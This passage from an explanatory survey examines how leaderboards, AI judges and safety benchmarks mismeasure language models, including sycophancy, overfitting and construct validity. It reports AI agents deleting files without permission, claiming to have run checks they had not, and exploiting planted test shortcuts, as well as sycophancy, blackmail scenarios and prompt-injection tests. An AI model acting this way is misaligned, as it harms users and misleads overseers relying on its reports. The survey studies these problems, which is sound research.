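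These corrections are useful, but LMSYS points out that they rest on observational data. A long answer may win because it includes reasoning that the user needed, in which case the correction wrongly lowers the model's score. The corrections also cover only the features that somebody thought to measure. Arena later added a control for positive sentiment and similarly warned that positive answers may also be better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also controls for loading time. None of these controls would correct for a confident falsehood of normal length.

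Controlling length in the test data can also go wrong. RewardBench, which tests models that predict preferences, has a rule meant to keep the better answers from being the longer ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that this rule reversed the bias, so that always picking the shorter answer gets 59.7% of the pairs right.

### Later tests of AI judges

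Newer judges may be less biased towards longer answers. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of 21 judges, based on about 541,000 judgements, that found this bias to be negligible. But a judge can be unaffected by irrelevant changes because it is insensitive to all changes, so the team tested how judges responded to both relevant and irrelevant ones.

In this study, seven AI judges scored scientific claims and edited versions of them. Some edits changed only the presentation. Others made a claim go further than its evidence, for example by turning "in this basin" into "in all basins" or by deleting a "may". Human annotators confirmed which edits had made the claim worse. The judges gave graded scores, and the threshold for a changed verdict was set so that each judge ignored at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges ignored 94.5% of the harmless edits but caught only 31.9%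 of the harmful ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56.1%. Deleted hedges were the hardest to catch, at 21%. Most of the seven are small, cheap models and the task is narrow, so a leading model might do much better. The result is still a concern for anyone who wants to use a judge to tell a careful variant from an overconfident one.

Human raters have similar weaknesses. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or ungrammatical. Chen and colleagues also trained a simple predictor on surface features such as length and punctuation. It matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, an older test with pairs of answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Voters may have gone by appearance, or the better answers may also have tended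 to look different. Either way, a judge could agree with two thirds of those votes without understanding the answers.

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They used five benchmarks with known answers and made the multiple-choice questions open-ended. A judge without access to the correct answers compared the models' responses in pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model turned those comparisons into a ranking. On four of the benchmarks, this ranking disagreed with the ranking by accuracy on only 6 to 9% of model pairs. Correcting for style and for the judge's possible bias toward its own model family made little difference.

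The method worked tolerably even with a judge that was bad at the task. The judge could answer only 4.9% of the hard factual questions in SimpleQA, but its comparisons put 80% of model pairs in the right order. When it instead marked each answer as right or wrong, it ordered about 62% of pairs correctly.

In about 58% of comparisons, the two answers were both right or both wrong, so the judge had to choose on something other than correctness. One cue was whether a model went on repeating itself after its final answer. In an experiment on 500 pairs, adding such repetition to an answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. The effect disappeared when one answer was right and the other wrong. Models that repeat themselves also tend to be less accurate, so this superficial cue improved the ranking.

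These results are compatible with those from the Llama-3-8B variants. Remeli and Hardt ranked models of many sizes from many developers and told the judge to pick the answer more likely to be correct. Two variants of one base model will more often both be right or both be wrong, and then the judge can choose by style. A judge could therefore rank base models well but rank variants of the same base model poorly. The study also didn't test whether the rankings stay accurate when a developer trains a model to win such comparisons instead of to do the task well.

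### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-documented failure of preference data involved two versions of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI periodically updated the model with further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their own good. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

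OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings probably made things worse. This was an early assessment, not a controlled experiment, so it's uncertain how much the ratings contributed. It's much clearer that the A/B test failed, because users compared two differently trained versions of GPT-4o and their approval helped launch the one that OpenAI withdrew within days. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches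 over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good.

### What preference scores are good for

Preference scores still measure qualities that answer keys can't, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder or which explanation suits a beginner better. In such tasks, style is a large part of what makes an answer good. Arena's visitors also write their own prompts, so the questions keep changing and are hard to memorise, although developers can privately test several versions there before releasing one. Asking people is probably the best way for a developer to find out whether they will enjoy using a variant.

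Votes are a poor guide when voters can't check an answer, or when they enjoy an answer that is bad for them. Arena now assesses alignment separately, through an Alignment Index it introduced in November 2026. The index is based on 90,000 sessions in which 27 models worked as agents. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

Since votes are expensive, it would help if ordinary benchmarks could predict them. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried to achieve this by giving some questions more weight than others. They used results for more than 4,000 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. A model's new score sᵢ is the weighted sum of its results on the individual questions. For every pair in which model i ranks above model j in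 the target ranking, training adjusts the weights to reduce

log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, except that a model's strength now comes from its benchmark answers and not directly from votes.

The team learned the weights on smaller models and tested them on larger ones. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, replacing equal weights with the learned ones raised the correlation with a target ranking from 0.15 to 0.71 for helpfulness and from 0.20 to 0.71 for honesty. Using only the most relevant of 52 tasks gave correlations of 0.49 for helpfulness and 0.54 for honesty. With a different helpfulness target, the reweighted benchmark reached only 0.33. Good results generally required about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Twenty well-chosen models would have been enough, but the team could identify them only afterwards.

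The target rankings in this study came from reward models, not human votes. These networks, trained to predict ratings by humans or by GPT-4, scored each model's answers to the IFEval prompts. A high "honesty" score therefore means that a reward model would probably rate the answers as honest, and style may influence that rating as much as it influences any other judge's. The method also reproduces whatever preferences are built into its target. If OpenAI had used its A/B results from April 2025 as the target, the method would have given extra weight to any questions on which the sycophantic version did better.

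## What happens when developers train and select for the leaderboard?

Developers see benchmark scores and Arena ratings while they are still deciding how to fine-tune a model, and they keep the variants that score well. Over many rounds, these choices start to fit the quirks of one test, such as which questions it happens to contain. This is called adaptive overfitting. It can happen even if the questions stay secret and never enter training data, because every score reveals a little about the answers.

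### Overfitting to a secret test

Suppose a secret test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 500 sheets of random guesses and learns only the total score of each. About 250 sheets score above 50% by luck, typically with a little over 51% of the answers right. The contestant then answers each question by majority vote among those 250 sheets. Their small advantages add up, so the final sheet scores about 65% on this test, though it would score 50% on a new one.

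Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, trace this kind of attack to Blum and Hardt, who also proposed a defence called the Ladder. A leaderboard that uses the Ladder announces a new score only when it clearly beats the best so far, so most submissions reveal almost nothing. The number of questions needed to keep the record accurate over k submissions then grows only with log k. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers already behave roughly this way, because they mostly respond to convincing improvements over the record. That would explain why a study of more than 100 contests on the machine learning competition website Kaggle found little severe overfitting.

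The explanation is weaker for a leaderboard that reports several scores. A variant that isn't the best on average may still be the best at mathematics, or under some other weighting of the tests, so many more submissions produce useful feedback. Allouah and Duchi prove that once the number of separate scores reaches some multiple of log k, where k is the number of submissions, the number of questions needed can grow with √k. Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

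They also attacked four real sets of results, including one from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their program created random "routers", which sent each question to one of two language models, and then combined them by majority vote into a final router. The program received a router's scores on the separate tests only if no earlier router had scored higher on all of them. In all 250 trials on the Open LLM Leaderboard data, the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. When the program received only average scores that set a new record, this happened in 61% of trials.

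The attack used 32,768 submissions, about three times the number of models that Hugging Face ever evaluated. It proves that the weakness exists, but Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often it arises in ordinary development.

### The best of many variants

A developer can also get an inflated rating by testing many variants and publishing the best result. Suppose N variants have the same true rating, and their measured ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best measured rating will exceed the true rating by an average of 10 × E(N) points, where E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

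| Variants tested | Expected error in the best rating (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

On Arena in November 2026, 20 points was more than half the gap between first place and 15th.

Variants usually differ in true skill as well. If their true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best-scoring of ten will appear about 22 points better than the average variant but will actually be about 11 points better.

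### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers train and select models for Chatbot Arena, using combined records of 2 million comparisons that covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena let companies test unreleased variants under anonymous labels, see the results privately, and withdraw the variants they didn't want. In a sample of comparisons collected in early 2025, the team identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models.

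The team also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for a larger Aya model received 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

Arena's operators, then called LMArena, disputed much of the study. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their ratings is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer who publishes the better of two ratings exploits that noise. The intervals extended about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10, as in the table above.

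LMArena had a better case against the study's simulation. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from testing 10. LMArena replied that the result depends entirely on an arbitrary choice of how widely the ratings vary. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find a better variant is one purpose of a benchmark. LMArena's own simulation, which used identical variants and real Arena data, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

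Both estimates fit the same formula, but with different standard deviations. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a gain of 11 from 50 implies about 5. Even with a standard deviation of 5, the best of 27 equally good variants would be overrated by about 10 points. LMArena is therefore probably right that luck alone can't add 50 or 100 points, but 10 points is more than the 7-point gap between the top two models in November 2026.

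LMArena also argues that the bias vanishes as new users vote on the released model. New votes do correct a score that was high by luck, but only gradually if the old votes still count. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would leave about three fifths of the bias.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says the policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone, and that LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The policy published by LMSYS (2024) mentions "preview testing" with open-source and commercial developers. But LMArena also promised that a future version would explicitly allow several variants per company, which suggests that the old wording was unclear. Singh and many of the co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they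 began the study after noticing that Arena was showing a Cohere model relatively rarely. That gives them an interest in the outcome, but it doesn't account for the 27 variants.

Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, noticed in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that Arena's first replies avoided the main issue. Arena said it published only the score of the model a company released, but the company could release whichever variant had scored best. Willison wanted a note beside each top model giving the number of variants tested and all their scores. Readers could then use a table like the one above to estimate how much of a lead was luck.

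### Training for votes

Companies that test more models on Arena also receive more of its data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models received 29.7% between them. Part of the reason is that Arena showed some models much more often than others. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while those from the start-up Reka appeared in at most 3.3%. Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

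To find out how much this data could help, the team fine-tuned three variants of one base model with 7 billion weights. Each variant got the same amount of training, but the share of Arena data was 0%, 30% or 70%. GPT-4o then compared each variant's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
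| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate but did not raise its score on the exam questions in MMLU. LMArena objects that the experiment used an AI judge and 500 fixed prompts instead of the live Arena, so it can't show how many more votes a model would win there after such training. Singh and colleagues treat the result as a sign of overfitting, but training on real requests may also have made the model better at answering them, and chat data is unlikely to teach the law or chemistry in MMLU. The experiment doesn't show whether the judge preferred the new answers for their substance or their style.

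Style clearly mattered for Llama 4 Maverick. In its April 2025 launch text, which Willison reproduced, Meta cited an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released a different version for download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons and said that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model for human preference. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the answers in those comparisons were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

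Arena then tested the released version. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that it ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meta said it experimented with many versions. Despite its title, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that the submitted model had "Experimental" in its name.

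Voters preferred the experimental version, and fresh votes would probably have confirmed its rating, so luck is a poor explanation for this gap. But the rating didn't apply to the model people could download, even though both were called Llama 4 Maverick.

Arena changed its rules after these disputes. In May 2025, it began marking a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes (LMArena, 2025). Arena also promised a public list of retired models. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) extends the label, now "preliminary", to every model that Arena first tested anonymously. A company that wants a score for a model on early release must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model until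 it can test it again.

These rules deal fairly well with lucky scores and substituted models. But companies may still test several variants privately, and only they see the results. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit how many variants each company can test at a time, for example to three. Without those changes, voters' taste for a certain style still influences which variant a company releases.

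### How merges filled the Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard used public questions and accepted models from anyone. Around December 2023, the user xxyyy123 complained in *Brainstorming*, a discussion on Hugging Face's website, that merged models and models trained with DPO had taken the top places. Another user listed the largest gain that any variant of Mistral-7B had made over its base model on each test. The gains were 35.3 points on GSM8K, 30.6 on TruthfulQA and 13.1 on ARC, but only 5.1 on HellaSwag, 4.2 on Winogrande and 1.1 on MMLU.

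Each of those figures is the best of many attempts, but luck can't produce gains of 30 points on tests with hundreds of questions. Some of the GSM8K gain may be real mathematical skill. The TruthfulQA gain is more worrying for anyone interested in alignment. Hugging Face later said some instruction datasets included GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

In *Expand the existing or introduce a new "knowledge base" of the leaderboard*, a user describes how some people simply merged the top-scoring models and got a higher score. This can produce a better model if the originals have different weaknesses. But the originals may also have scored well through luck or leaked answers. Merging them can pass on the leaked answers, and choosing the best of many merges adds more luck. One participant in *Brainstorming* predicted that the community would drift, without anyone intending it, towards datasets that matched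 the tests ever more closely. In effect, thousands of people were together selecting for high scores, as a single developer does when testing private variants.

The maintainers replied that it was hard to know what data a model had been trained on, and that they were working on tools to detect contamination. They also pointed out that a contaminated model isn't necessarily bad. When ajibawa-2023, in *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, asked for merges to be ranked separately, the maintainers declined because some merges were high-quality. Instead, they introduced a "merge" tag and an option to display it. The tag depended on uploaders being honest, and one user doubted it would make any real difference. The same user had seen people release versions 1, 2 and 3 of a model within days to gain a fraction of a point, and found such models worse at tasks like storytelling.

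The second version of the leaderboard, released in June 2024, was a more thorough remedy. Hugging Face chose harder tests, let users vote on which models to evaluate first, and highlighted a hand-picked list of useful models. It names five models from the old top ten whose rank stayed fairly stable. All five came from companies rather than hobbyists, and they include Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct and the chat variant of Yi-1.5-34B.

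The leaderboard closed in March 2025. Hugging Face employee burtenshaw announced that it was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended community leaderboards instead, so that one company would no longer have to evaluate every model. He didn't mention gaming or contamination, so it would be a guess to call either the reason. Some users were upset to lose the only place where they could compare their models with everyone else's. Another user, Quazim0t0, thanked the team for the incentive to make better models and fondly remembered reaching 112th place.

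### When a ranking survives

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the studies of equal training and the Ladder, accepts many of these criticisms but defends benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) summarises the case against them, including gaming and overfitting. Yet he also calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" (Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). The main example is ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. In 2012, a neural network easily beat other methods on it, which started the boom in deep learning.

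Hardt's defence relies on the difference between scores and rankings. An article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, also called *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy web images to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible, apart from its size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. But accuracy figures often fail to carry over, even between similar datasets.

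Overfitting can therefore inflate every score and still leave the ranking correct. Suppose A's score is its true performance T_A plus inflation b_A, and B's score is T_B + b_B. If A is truly better, it stays ahead as long as

T_A − T_B > b_B − b_A.

The ranking survives if the inflation is about equal or the true gap is large.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested this with 36,000 trained models in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They used eight network designs for each of five tasks, three of which involved fine-tuning language models. They did 30 runs per design and tried 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, in each run. They then chose the best combination using either separate validation data, which is the proper method, or the test data.

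Choosing on the test raised the average score in all 40 cases, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. When every model had this advantage, only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, and the models in each pair were too close to tell apart anyway. When only one model at a time had the advantage, 18 of the 40 moved up at least one place. This is good evidence that overfitting distorts a ranking much more when it is unequal than when all the models share it.

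But trying 30 random combinations is a mild form of overfitting, because it doesn't use earlier scores to decide what to try next. AI agents that tune models do use earlier scores, and they may also take shortcuts. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to raise a public test score on small artificial datasets, each with a planted shortcut that would fail on hidden data. AI judges found that 57% of the final solutions exploited the shortcut. Telling the agents not to exploit it lowered the rate by only 6 points. The rate was 16% in the task closest to pure adaptive overfitting, where the labels were random. Agents more often exploited overlaps between the training data and the public test. Two developers who leave tuning to agents could easily end up with scores inflated by very different amounts without knowing it.

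The evidence for stable rankings mostly comes from models that differ a lot, such as older and newer network designs. Variants of one base model are often much closer, and their developers put very different amounts of effort into a leaderboard. Suppose one company tests 27 equally good variants on Arena and a rival tests one, and each score has the 10-point error used above. The first company's best score will be about 20 points too high on average because of luck, so the rival will usually rank lower unless its model is truly more than 20 points better. If both test 27, these gains cancel on average and the better model will usually rank first, though both ratings will be too high.

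## Do alignment and safety benchmarks measure alignment?

A benchmark can be precise, free of leaked questions and equally familiar to every model, and still rank models by something other than alignment. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, which studies properties such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Alignment raises the same problem, because an evaluator sees what a model does in a few situations and has to infer how it tends to behave in general.

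### The parts of construct validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide construct validity into several parts, four of which matter most here.

Content validity is how well a test covers the property it is meant to measure. A test of honesty that asks only about common misconceptions leaves out flattery, invented references and false claims to have finished a task. Gaps like this are common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only risks that researchers already understand, typically with fixed prompts.

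Convergent validity is agreement between tests of the same property. If two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests rank ten fine-tuned variants in nearly opposite orders, either at least one test measures something else, or "refusing harmful requests" is really two properties.

A benchmark has discriminant validity if its scores don't closely track scores on tests of other properties. One item in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A biased model might pick John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on BBQ tracks scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with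 a new model.

Predictive validity is how well scores forecast behaviour in use. OpenAI's launch tests for the sycophantic GPT-4o update had too little of it.

Predicting harm also takes information that a benchmark score doesn't contain. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of one benchmark's requests about self-harm and 84.8% of its requests for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying each failure rate by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. By this estimate, the model would fail on self-harm about once in 90,000 requests of all kinds and on sexual content about once in 110, or roughly 800 times as often. (Their published table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match the table's own inputs.) These rates still don't account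 for how much damage each failure does.

### What TruthfulQA rewards

TruthfulQA was the clearer of the two alignment tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard. For it, Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. A language model learns from human writing, so it may repeat the same falsehoods. The best model in the original study was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models generally did worst, so at that point the test seemed to measure something quite different from ability.

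By 2024 the pattern had reversed. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a rank correlation of 0.81 between general capability and scores on the multiple-choice version. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the original study mainly had models write their own answers. Still, newer models may score higher simply because they recognise more misconceptions.

Many answers in the multiple-choice version can also be guessed without reading the questions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, could score 79.6% this way. The test's creators replied in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* that each question had one correct option and four or five incorrect ones. They had meant evaluators to compare the probabilities a model gives to the separate answers, but many people showed the model all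 the options at once. Since many answers paraphrase one another, a model could then do well by picking the odd one out. The creators released a new version with two options per question.

With only two options, a model can't find the answer by picking the odd one out, but style can still reveal it. According to *judging by the cover*, 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and true answers are slightly longer and more hedged. These differences could also affect the leaderboard's likelihood scoring. Yi-1.5-34B's chat variant outscores its base model, perhaps because training made it more truthful, or perhaps only because training raised the probability of cautious sentences that begin with "No". *HalluLens* (2025) adds that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date, so a well-informed model can lose points for correct answers.

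*TruthfulQA* (2021) concludes that a model that scores well may still be untruthful in a specialised field, whereas a low score reveals a real weakness. This asymmetry applies to most alignment tests. If a model lies to a user in a realistic test, the evaluator learns that it sometimes lies, but if it never lies, the evaluator learns only how it behaves in the situations tested.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

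These faults are widespread. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 that introduced a suitable language model benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined the property they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1% of the total, often had contested definitions because people disagree about what "harmlessness" means. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

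The review has limits. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out tests that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

The team makes eight recommendations. The table applies each of them to an imaginary test of sycophancy.

| Recommendation | Example for a test of sycophancy |
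|---|---|
| Define the property | Decide whether praising a bad poem counts, or only agreeing with a false claim |
| Measure only that property | Check that the model knows the right answer, so that ignorance doesn't count as flattery |
| Use a representative set of tasks | Draw on the range of things users ask about, not only trivia |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain what an old quiz leaves out when it becomes a sycophancy test |
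| Prepare for contamination | Keep some of the questions private |
| Compare models statistically | Publish error bars with the scores |
| Analyse the errors | Read the failures to see whether the model flattered the user or misread the question |
| Justify the test's validity | Compare the scores with flattery in real conversations |

Leaderboards rarely do the last of these, and it is probably the most important for alignment.

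### Safety scores and general capability

Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Their 2024 study remains the standard reference on how often safety benchmarks make this possible.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and BBH, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is

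capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each z is a rescaled test score and each w is that test's weight in the component. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results. Finally, the team calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety test, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps. The study gives correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means 0.787. In every row of the table, a higher test score means safer or better behaviour.

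| Test | What it looks at | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | An AI judge's ratings of conversations | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Human votes | 62.1% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
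| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, MT-Bench was as good a test of capability as most capability tests, although many developers treated it as a measure of alignment. More capable models were also more sycophantic, so a developer who relied on MT-Bench could have released increasingly sycophantic models while reporting steady progress. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly track capability.

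A safety test's correlation with capability doesn't establish whether the test is valid. Knowledge may help a model avoid some kinds of harm, in which case scores on a good test of those harms should rise with capability. Random numbers would also have a correlation near zero, so a low correlation isn't enough to make a test valid. ETHICS mostly tests a capability, while the sycophancy test comes closer to measuring a propensity. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a gap between the two in several benchmarks, where agents recognised that an action was unsafe but took it anyway.

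### Later tests with newer models

The broadest follow-up partly supports the 2024 results. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight of the benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems, and grouped the rest by the property each was supposed to measure. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests with the same label. For tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between tests with the same label were often near or below zero.

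Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than sharing a subject label, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the team classified formats only by whether they used an AI judge, a shared label no longer predicted closer agreement. Two honesty tests might therefore agree mainly because AI judges that favor the same style graded both.

The distinction between refusal and over-refusal did hold up well. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so their rankings on the two properties were strongly negatively correlated. The over-refusal tests apparently catch excessive caution, as researchers intended.

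Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked at benchmarks for agents. In R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions that an attacker has planted in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. The same 18 models ranked very differently on the three benchmarks. The table shows safety scores for five of them, on a scale from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest).

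| Model | R-Judge, safe records recognised | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 53.6% |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 77.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may score well because it can't complete the tasks.

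R-Judge has a different flaw in its headline score, F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690. It beats five of the 21 models with valid results, even though it can't distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

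Wang and colleagues also checked whether more capable models behave worse. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, and misbehaviour with fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets. The correlation between capability and good behaviour was −0.44 among the first 21 models and +0.07 among 19 further models. The samples are too small to prove that the relationship changed, but it would be unwise to assume that the negative correlations Ren and colleagues found will always hold as models develop.

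### Hidden factors behind the scores

A principal component is a convenient summary of scores, but psychologists usually prefer a latent-factor model, which allows for error in each test. It assumes that

x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's list of test scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L records how much each test depends on each ability, and e is the part of each score that is peculiar to one test. If honesty is separate from knowledge, honesty tests should depend on a factor of their own.

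Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted factor models to the results of 4,395 language models on 19 BBH tasks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. A single factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and language models with more weights scored higher on it. Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a stand-in for size. An alternative factor model, which included size and used S-shaped curves instead of straight lines, divided most of the shared variance among three factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

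That division seems to come mostly from the curves, because a version with the curves but without size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). Kearns's full model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than an earlier method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

This work doesn't yet help much in comparing the alignment of fine-tuned variants. BBH has no safety or alignment tests, as Kearns points out, so we can't tell from the data whether honesty would form its own factor. Variants of one base also nearly always have the same number of weights, so size can't explain why one scores higher than another.

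### What the correlations leave out about variants of one base

The 2024 study has the same limitation. Its chat models ranged from Qwen-1.5-0.5B, with a capability score of −7.56, to Mixtral 8x22B, with 4.85. When models differ that much, capability can easily dominate a comparison. Variants of one base model usually differ far less in capability, so other factors may determine their ranking.

A measure can even be misleading across different base models and useful within one. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its results. Lower is better. For answers that are either right or wrong, it is the average of

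(p − c)² + p(1 − p),

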